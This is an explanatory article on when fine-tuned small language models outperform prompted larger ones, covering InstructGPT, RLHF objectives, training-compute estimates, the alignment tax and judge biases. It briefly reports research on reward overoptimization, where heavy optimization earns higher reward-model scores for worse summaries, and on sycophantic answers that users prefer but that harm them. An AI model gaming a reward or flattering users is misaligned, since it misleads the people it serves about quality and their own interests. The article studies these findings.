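# When Targeted Fine-Tuning of Small Models Beats Prompting Much Larger Ones

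## Prompting, fine-tuning and model size

Prompting and fine-tuning are the two main ways of fitting a language model, a program that produces text, to a particular job. Prompting changes only the model's input, by adding instructions, background or worked examples, while fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its parameters, the numbers inside it. Larger models are generally more capable, and a very large model with careful instructions often beats a small one with some extra training, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known exception in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Paid judges preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

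When a small fine-tuned model beats a much larger prompted one, how surprising the result is depends on each model's earlier training and on what "larger" means when a company keeps its model's size secret.

### Parameters, pretraining and base models

A language model is a neural network, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers by which the network multiplies its input to produce an output. The "XL" version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. At 16 bits each, 3 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, while 175 billion take up 350 gigabytes.

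The parameters start out random, and pretraining sets their values. The developer splits a huge amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs it through the network in batches, and after each batch adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Suppose a shop wants to sort customer complaints by department. If it gives a base model a complaint about a double charge and asks who should handle it, the model may name the billing department. It may instead write a second complaint, because on the web one complaint often follows another.

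### Prompting

The simplest prompt for the shop's task contains an instruction, a list of the departments and the new complaint. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, called this zero-shot prompting because it includes no worked examples. A one-shot prompt includes one example. Few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. The general term is in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples have no effect once they are removed from the prompt. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, and found that the benefit of examples often grew with size. So prompting favored big models, at least with the base models of 2020.

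Newer models accept far longer inputs, which makes many-shot prompting possible. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) used up to almost 2,000 examples and got substantial improvements over few-shot prompts on every dataset. The shop might well need hundreds of examples. BANKING77, a public dataset of online-banking queries that *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses for many-shot tests, has 77 categories, so even five examples of each come to 385. More examples don't always help, though. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), GPT-4.1 did better with many examples on eight reasoning datasets but not on academic benchmarks. Longer prompts also take more computation. An 8-example prompt in that study took 1,277 tokens and a 150-example prompt took 23,921, and the model has to process the whole prompt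 again for each new query unless the provider caches the computation.

### Fine-tuning

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised training on demonstrations. The shop collects a few thousand complaints that its staff have already sorted and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective used in pretraining, with the correct department as the text to predict. Brown and colleagues say fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. After training, the prompt can be very short, perhaps only the complaint itself. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) distinguishes prompting, which searches among the behaviors a fixed model can already produce, from fine-tuning, which changes what those behaviors are. The two can be combined, since a tuned model still takes a prompt.

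Updating every weight takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The shop could keep one base model and a separate LoRA add-on for each of several jobs.

Demonstrations suit tasks with a right answer. If the shop wants a model to reply to the complaints, people will often find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write the ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of such comparisons. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, people first write demonstrations for a round of supervised training. They then rank several outputs for the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model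 toward outputs that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version.

The reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. For example, a script can test whether code runs correctly, or whether the refund in a draft reply matches the order record. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts each prompt several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

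Distillation trains one model on another model's outputs. A large "teacher" could sort the shop's backlog of unlabeled complaints, and a small "student" would then train on the teacher's answers. When a distilled model does well, its performance is partly due to the large model, which a comparison of parameter counts will not show.

### How much computing training takes

The standard estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs roughly 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. For D training tokens the total is therefore

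$$C \approx 6ND$$

in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The estimate leaves out the tables that convert tokens to numbers, and the part of the computation that grows with the length of the input. Kaplan and colleagues judged that part relatively small for the models they studied.

SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model listed in a table in *ÜberWeb* (2026), has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. SmolLM3-3B therefore used nearly two thirds of GPT-3's training compute, with less than 2% of its parameters. Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, used more than five times as much compute as GPT-3. A small model of 2026 may have taken a great deal of compute to train, even though it takes little to run, and this should temper any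 claim that fine-tuning alone let a small model catch up with a large one.

Fine-tuning takes little compute by comparison. If the shop has 5,000 complaints of 200 tokens each and passes over them three times, D is 3 million, and tuning a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a three-millionth of SmolLM3's pretraining. LoRA cuts this by about a third, because it skips calculating updates for the frozen weights. Those weights are still used in the forward pass and in carrying the error signal backward. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of training runs, therefore counts frozen weights at a reduced rate rather than ignoring them.

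Compute estimates for distillation and reinforcement learning need extra terms. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds two operations per teacher parameter for each token the teacher scores in distillation, and two per student parameter for each token the student generates in reinforcement learning. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, distillation takes 140 billion operations per token for the teacher and 18 billion for training the student. Anyone counting the compute has to decide whether to include the teacher's share, and that decision has practical consequences once laws base duties on FLOP counts.

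### What "small" means, and the trouble with secret sizes

There is no agreed size limit for a small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to serve one user, and says that most models under 10 billion parameters met this definition in 2025. *Less Is More* (2026), about models that run on phones, sets the limit at 3 billion. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, goes up to about 20 billion, with high-end laptops and workstations in mind. Ten billion is the most useful of the three limits for comparing tuning with prompting, since the tuned models in such studies mostly have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

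One complication is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. Trinity Large, also in the *ÜberWeb* table, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion at a time. Its computing cost per token is that of a fairly small model. Its memory needs are not, and nobody would call it small. (For such models N in the compute formula is the active count.)

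A worse problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. Two papers estimate these sizes from the models' outputs, using methods calibrated on models of known size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how often each model correctly continues passages from very familiar texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, on the grounds that larger models memorize more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, on the grounds that facts that cannot be deduced must be stored in the weights. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić estimates 122 billion parameters and Li estimates 2.2 trillion (90% interval 677 billion to 6.9 trillion).

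That is an eighteenfold disagreement, though not quite a contradiction, because Nikolić claims only lower bounds for closed models and the method is known to underestimate. It put one open model with a trillion parameters at "at least 111 billion." Still, the disagreement shows how little anyone outside the companies can say about the relative sizes of the models being compared. Some of the prompted models may not be large. Nikolić's point estimate for GPT-5.4-nano is about 4 billion parameters. If that is roughly right, a tuned 8-billion-parameter model that beats it is the larger of the two.

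### Three comparisons that people confuse

"A small tuned model beat a large one" can describe three quite different experiments.

The large model may be a base model, as GPT-3 was in the InstructGPT result. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, although Ouyang and colleagues also tested it with a few-shot prompt designed to make up for that. Such a comparison measures how much instruction training helps compared with greater size. In 2022 it helped a great deal, and developers acted on that finding, so the large models that companies sell today have all had instruction training. The result is therefore a poor guide to whether a small tuned model would beat one of them.

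A shop with complaints to sort must decide whether to train a small model on the examples it has or write a prompt for a large one that already follows instructions. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tests this choice for a system that asks users clarifying questions. It compares LoRA-tuned models with seven prompted ones, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol down to a 3-billion-parameter Granite model, and gives all seven prompted models the same instructions. Results of such experiments are mixed. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), a tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat a prompted 756-billion-parameter model by more than 20 percentage points at writing programs in FORM, a specialist language for symbolic algebra. But in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), tuning improved models of 7 and 8 billion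 parameters, but they still did worse than larger ones.

These experiments are useful for choosing a system but explain little about why it won, because the systems compared differ in more than size. The FORM model had trained on 4,633 verified examples. The model it was compared with had 6,000 characters of documentation and, by the paper's account, no FORM code in its pretraining. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) likewise compares tuned models with frontier models given zero-shot prompts. One way to separate the causes is to hold the model fixed, as *When Rubrics Change* (2026) did for essay scoring with Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning raised the model's F1 (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) from 0.222 to 0.353. Size can't account for that gain, though a zero-shot prompt is again a weak baseline.

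The remaining experiment is to tune both models on the same data and measure what size adds. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) makes both this comparison and the previous one, on the task of writing software test cases. A tuned Mistral model matched OpenAI's untuned GPT-4.1 models, but the GPT-4.1 models moved ahead again once they were tuned too.

Larger models do not always regain their advantage in this way. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies for giving the two methods different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples, and others for cutting the fine-tuning short, which favors prompting. They invented artificial languages that no model could have seen in pretraining, and supplied the same strings either as training data or in the prompt. They then tested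 whether a model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than almost grammatical ones. Across 18 open models from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods performed equally on strings from a different one. Larger models were better at learning from the prompt, but after fine-tuning they were no better than small ones. However, artificial grammars require no knowledge of the world, and models with 13 billion parameters are far smaller than frontier models, so the finding probably applies best to tasks like the shop's, where the examples contain nearly everything a model needs.

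## The InstructGPT result and what "preferred" means

GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked. When researchers gave it a short program and asked what one of the lists in it was for, it sometimes replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer. Ouyang and colleagues blamed the training objective, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following instructions. A larger model with the same objective would not necessarily follow instructions any better, so they trained GPT-3 further on the judgments of about 40 contractors.

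### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The contractors, or labelers, came from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI screened them for how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. In the reward model's dataset, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 3.5% asked the model to classify something, as the shop sorting its complaints would.

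The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by labelers. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine outputs ranked by a labeler. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model scored the outputs.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, because larger reward models took more compute and could be unstable in training. The smallest InstructGPT therefore learned from a model more than four times its size, which is a weaker form of the help a student model gets in distillation.

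### The reward model and the objective

The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. In each pair, call the answer that the labeler preferred $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

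where $E$ is an average over the labeled data and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a labeler is equally likely to choose either. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the choices that labelers actually made.

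In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model is adjusted to maximize

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model gave it. The middle term penalizes drift from the supervised model, and $\beta$, which OpenAI set at 0.02, is the penalty's weight. If training has doubled the probability of every token in a 100-token answer, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4. That cancels the score advantage of an answer that labelers would choose four times out of five. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

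The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, and optimizing hard against it produces outputs that score well because of its errors. When Ouyang and colleagues varied $\beta$, human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best around 0.01 to 0.02.

### 1.3 billion parameters against 175 billion

For the main test, the researchers used prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its output to that of a shared baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after supervised training only. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

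The paper states that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but gives no head-to-head percentage for that pair. The evidence is a graph in which the small model has a higher win rate than GPT-3 against the same third model. The result therefore appears to be inferred from two separate comparisons.

Such inferences can go wrong, because preferences need not be consistent across pairs. The reward model's formula implies a rule for making them. If A beats the common opponent with probability $p_A$ and B does so with probability $p_B$, then

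$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B. Other results in the paper make it possible to check the rule. OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. InstructGPT's win rate against the common opponent was 73.4%, FLAN's was 29.8% and T0's was 26.8%. The rule predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88% of the time. When labelers compared them directly, the figures were 78% and 79%. The rule picked the right winner both times and exaggerated the margin by about nine points. So the small InstructGPT probably did beat GPT-3, but the size of its victory is uncertain.

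Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (plus or minus 4). Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward-model score. The prompt reduced InstructGPT's lead over an even split from 35 points to 21. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers also preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt.

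The test prompts came from people who were using an InstructGPT model, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. They also hired new labelers, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones.

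### The beaten rival was a base model

Tuning the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for the supervised version and 60 for the final version, about 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size, and that investing in the alignment of existing models was therefore more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution."

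*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures this as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more pretraining compute a model would need to do as well without the improvement. It estimates InstructGPT's gain at 130 on some benchmarks and 3,900 on preference ratings. The paper also gives reasons to doubt these estimates, including that the measure means little when extra pretraining barely improves the baseline. That is a serious concern here because GPT-3 was a base model. A much larger base model might know far more and still answer a question with more questions. The estimated gain would then be enormous, but it would be a poor measure of ability.

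Fine-tuning did not always beat prompting. Labelers rated versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets, with roughly a million examples each, about level with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the data. Public datasets lean toward classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT was trained on the same kinds of requests it was tested on.

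Large models were soon trained to follow instructions too. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's paid service. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the three-stage recipe as the canonical approach, used for GPT-4, Claude and other frontier models. A small model can therefore no longer win just because it is the only one trained to follow instructions.

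### What the small model did not win

Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT, but it was the weaker model on most standard tests. The table gives scores for prompts that included worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. In SQuADv2 it answers questions about a passage, and in DROP it answers questions that often require counting or arithmetic. The last row is translation, and higher scores are better in every row.

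| Model | HellaSwag (% correct) | SQuADv2 (F1) | DROP (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 55.0 | 58.9 | 25.4 | 31.4 |
| RLHF without pretraining text, 1.3B | 53.0 | 48.1 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3B | 55.9 | 58.3 | 23.9 | 27.7 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 79.1 | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 |
| RLHF without pretraining text, 175B | 75.9 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 82.0 | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 |

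The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 beat the small InstructGPT by 11 to 23 points, which is compatible with labelers preferring the small model's outputs. Someone who asks for an advertisement will usually prefer a mediocre one to fluent text that isn't an advertisement, even if the model that wrote the fluent text is better at French.

The results on truthfulness are mixed. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In human ratings, the larger InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Its automatic score was higher than GPT-3's, at 28.5% truthful and informative against 19.3%, but Ouyang and colleagues credit two of the benchmark's creators with pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

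In one of the paper's best-known results, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time on tasks such as summarization, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also met explicit constraints more often, such as a two-paragraph limit. The main results on both measures pool the three model sizes because there was too little data to separate them, so they don't show how the small model performed on its own.

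### The alignment tax

The table also shows what RLHF cost. Without the pretraining term in the objective, the 175-billion-parameter model lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used the term for the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

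$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after alignment training. A negative value is a gain. Ouyang and colleagues cared about the tax because developers might not adopt an alignment method that makes their models worse at other things.

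To repair the losses, they mixed GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every episode. This recovered most of the lost performance and left labelers' preferences almost unchanged, though translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3's level. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the drift penalty instead did not restore the scores, even at a hundred times the usual $\beta$, which made the reward much worse.

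It is not settled whether small models lose more from this training than large ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "severe" losses for smaller models, whereas models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests when the prompt contained no examples and held level when it did. In the InstructGPT results, by contrast, the largest model lost more points than the smallest on all four benchmarks in the table before the repair, and their losses were similar after it. More recent evidence favors large models, at least for fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures how much instruction training widens the gap in unpredictability between human and machine writing. In three families of open models, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, it widened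 the gap less in larger models.

The alignment tax also depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the tax rose with the reward, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between the two among the methods tested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the tax partly recoverable and sometimes negative. Anyone who tunes a small model and still needs its other abilities should test those abilities before and after tuning.

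### An earlier result with a stronger rival

In a forerunner of InstructGPT, the larger model was fine-tuned rather than a base model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts. They started with models already trained to imitate the summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries, in a dataset that grew to 64,832 comparisons, and the team applied reinforcement learning as in InstructGPT.

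Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. This is again a comparison through a common reference, but unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the larger model's lower score, since it had trained on the same task. It did worse because imitation trains a model to reproduce careless summaries along with good ones, while training on comparisons favors the better ones.

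The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test what the same effort would have achieved if labelers had written high-quality demonstrations instead. Size also still helped, since their 6.7-billion-parameter model significantly outperformed the 1.3-billion one.

They also found that as they weakened the drift penalty and optimized harder against an early reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries labelers liked less.

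### Whose preferences?

All these win rates measure preference satisfaction, which is how often a stated group of judges prefers one model's outputs to another's. A win rate can change if the judges, instructions, prompts or comparison models change.

InstructGPT's judges were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. The judges hadn't written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted. The customers were an unusual group, because OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The judges agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one judge, to save money.

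OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions telling labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The instructions also told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. This makes the win rates a little more impressive, because labelers judged the models by a slightly different standard from the one used in training.

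Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to a specific group's preferences for a specific application, and they do not claim that this group was the right one. This is often not a drawback for a company with a narrow task, since it can choose who judges the model's outputs.

### Length and agreement

Judges can also be swayed by features that have little to do with quality, of which length is the best documented. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length cut the models' win rate against the Reddit authors by about 5 points, and length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. Their reward model was more biased toward length than people were. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while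 the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference in the data for longer responses. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the scores of three recent 8-billion-parameter reward models still correlated with response length, at about 0.27 to 0.37 on one benchmark. A proposed correction left two of these correlations roughly unchanged and increased the third.

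A correlation with length is not always a bias, however, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human judges compared outputs designed to differ in quality. The better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the judges chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then made versions with the lengths reversed, but this could not isolate the bias because rewriting an answer to a new length may also change its quality.

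Agreement with the user is the other feature that worries researchers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments about conflicts such as a quarrel with a friend, with 1,604 participants in total. Participants rated answers that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, so the answers they preferred were probably worse for them.

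It is less clear whether ordinary preference data contains the same bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the responses were in three large datasets of human choices. They took the percentage of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of users, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Part of this preference is reasonable, since users are often right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The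 bias seems to depend heavily on who is judging and what researchers ask them to do.

Biases of this size could hardly produce an 85% win rate by themselves, but they matter more for the 1.3-billion-parameter result, whose margin is unknown. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to mark down rambling answers but did not report win rates adjusted for length. Their agreement figures are only partly reassuring because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, judges who work under the same conditions can share a bias. The new labelers came from the same vendors as the old ones. Their votes are good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned individual labelers' quirks, but they could not reveal a bias both groups shared.

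## What training can convey that a prompt cannot

Even with the best prompt that OpenAI's researchers could find, GPT-3 performed worse than an InstructGPT of the same size. Both models had the same pretraining, so fine-tuning must account for the gap. It may have taught the model something new or brought out abilities that the prompt did not. This distinction matters when choosing between a small tuned model and a large prompted one, because a better prompt might be enough if the large model already has the ability, but otherwise it has to be taught.

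### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. The shop's base model already names the right department some of the time, so training it to do so every time would mostly be elicitation. Training it on the shop's own product codes, which appear nowhere on the web, would teach it something. (Safety testers need the distinction too, since a model may have a dangerous ability that their prompts fail to elicit.)

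The line between eliciting a capability and creating one is hard to draw because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking no behavior is new to it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a practical criterion based on whether the model could have produced the behavior within a realistic number of attempts. Training that makes a behavior more frequent counts as elicitation if the behavior already turned up in ordinary use or could be found by sampling many answers and picking the best. Training creates a capability when it brings within reach a behavior that sampling would not have found, for instance because it takes a long chain of unlikely steps.

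Elicitation can still change behavior dramatically. For reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the ideal result satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R_a - R_b}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ and $q$ are the probabilities of two answers, $a$ and $b$, before and after training, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.02, as for InstructGPT, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than its rival overtakes it once its score is 0.28 higher, which on the reward model's scale means that labelers would choose it only 57% of the time. (This leaves out InstructGPT's extra term for predicting ordinary text.)

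Real training falls short of this ideal because it can reward only answers the model generates, and a one-in-a-million answer may never come up. Demonstrations avoid this problem because a person or a larger model supplies the answer. Li and Liu therefore argue that the important factors are where the answers come from and how far training can move the model from its starting point. They reject the common view that supervised training only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers.

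### How much of tuning is selection

In the 2023 LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. In the "unlocking spell" study, published the same year, Lin and colleagues used only a carefully designed prompt, with no training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites further work in which alignment training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer and the words that mark its style.

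If this were the whole story, a small tuned model would keep its lead over a large one only until someone found the right prompt. But the hypothesis is hard to test as stated, since "knowledge" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it in bits. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

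$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$, and $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or the added weights from LoRA, so all three ways of adapting a model can be compared by length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

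Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers report the shortest they found. They adapted models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to school mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some of these tasks. The smallest model, stored at 16 bits per weight, is about 40,000 times that size.

That supports the hypothesis, but another of their results limits it. Models fresh from pretraining could also perform strongly, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best level, which is a lot of information for choosing a format. After the developers' own post-training, far shorter programs were enough, so post-training had made it easy to reach performance that pretraining made possible.

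Experiments on the amount of data also give mixed evidence. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. With 6,400 solutions seen once each, the model averaged 10.6% on three difficult mathematics and science tests. With 400 solutions seen sixteen times each, for the same number of training steps, it averaged 26.1%. When the solutions came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the scores were 2.2% without repetition and 20.6% with it. Solutions from such a small model can't have contained much mathematics that the larger model lacked, so repetition was probably stabilizing a way of working that the larger model could already manage.

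If tuning only selected a format, however, its benefits should run out after a few examples. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that larger tuning sets keep improving performance, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues name two critics who reject the hypothesis for this reason. How much the extra data helps varies by task. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to extract shared, unique and conflicting information. A quarter of the training data made it competitive with a 35-billion-parameter model, and the rest added little.

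Some results are very hard to explain as selection. The model that learned to write FORM programs had seen no FORM code in pretraining, according to its developers, and Ghosh and colleagues invented their languages for the experiment. The hypothesis works best for style, format and tasks that the web covers well, and badly for the private facts and local rules that a company often wants its model to learn.

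### Do prompts hold too little information?

A prompt of a few pages can carry more information than the labels on thousands of training examples, so the amount of information in the labels does not by itself explain why tuning works. Suppose the shop has 5,000 complaints sorted among four departments. Each label carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the labels carry at most 10,000 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 words carries up to $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so a prompt of 3,800 tokens could carry about 63,000 bits.

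Both figures are upper limits. Sensible English is far more predictable than random words, but even at 3 bits per token the prompt would hold 11,400 bits. The labels also add less than their maximum when the model can partly predict them. If it already gives the right department a probability of 80% and divides the rest equally among the other three, each label adds about 1.04 bits on average, or 5,200 in all, which is less than half of what the prompt would hold.

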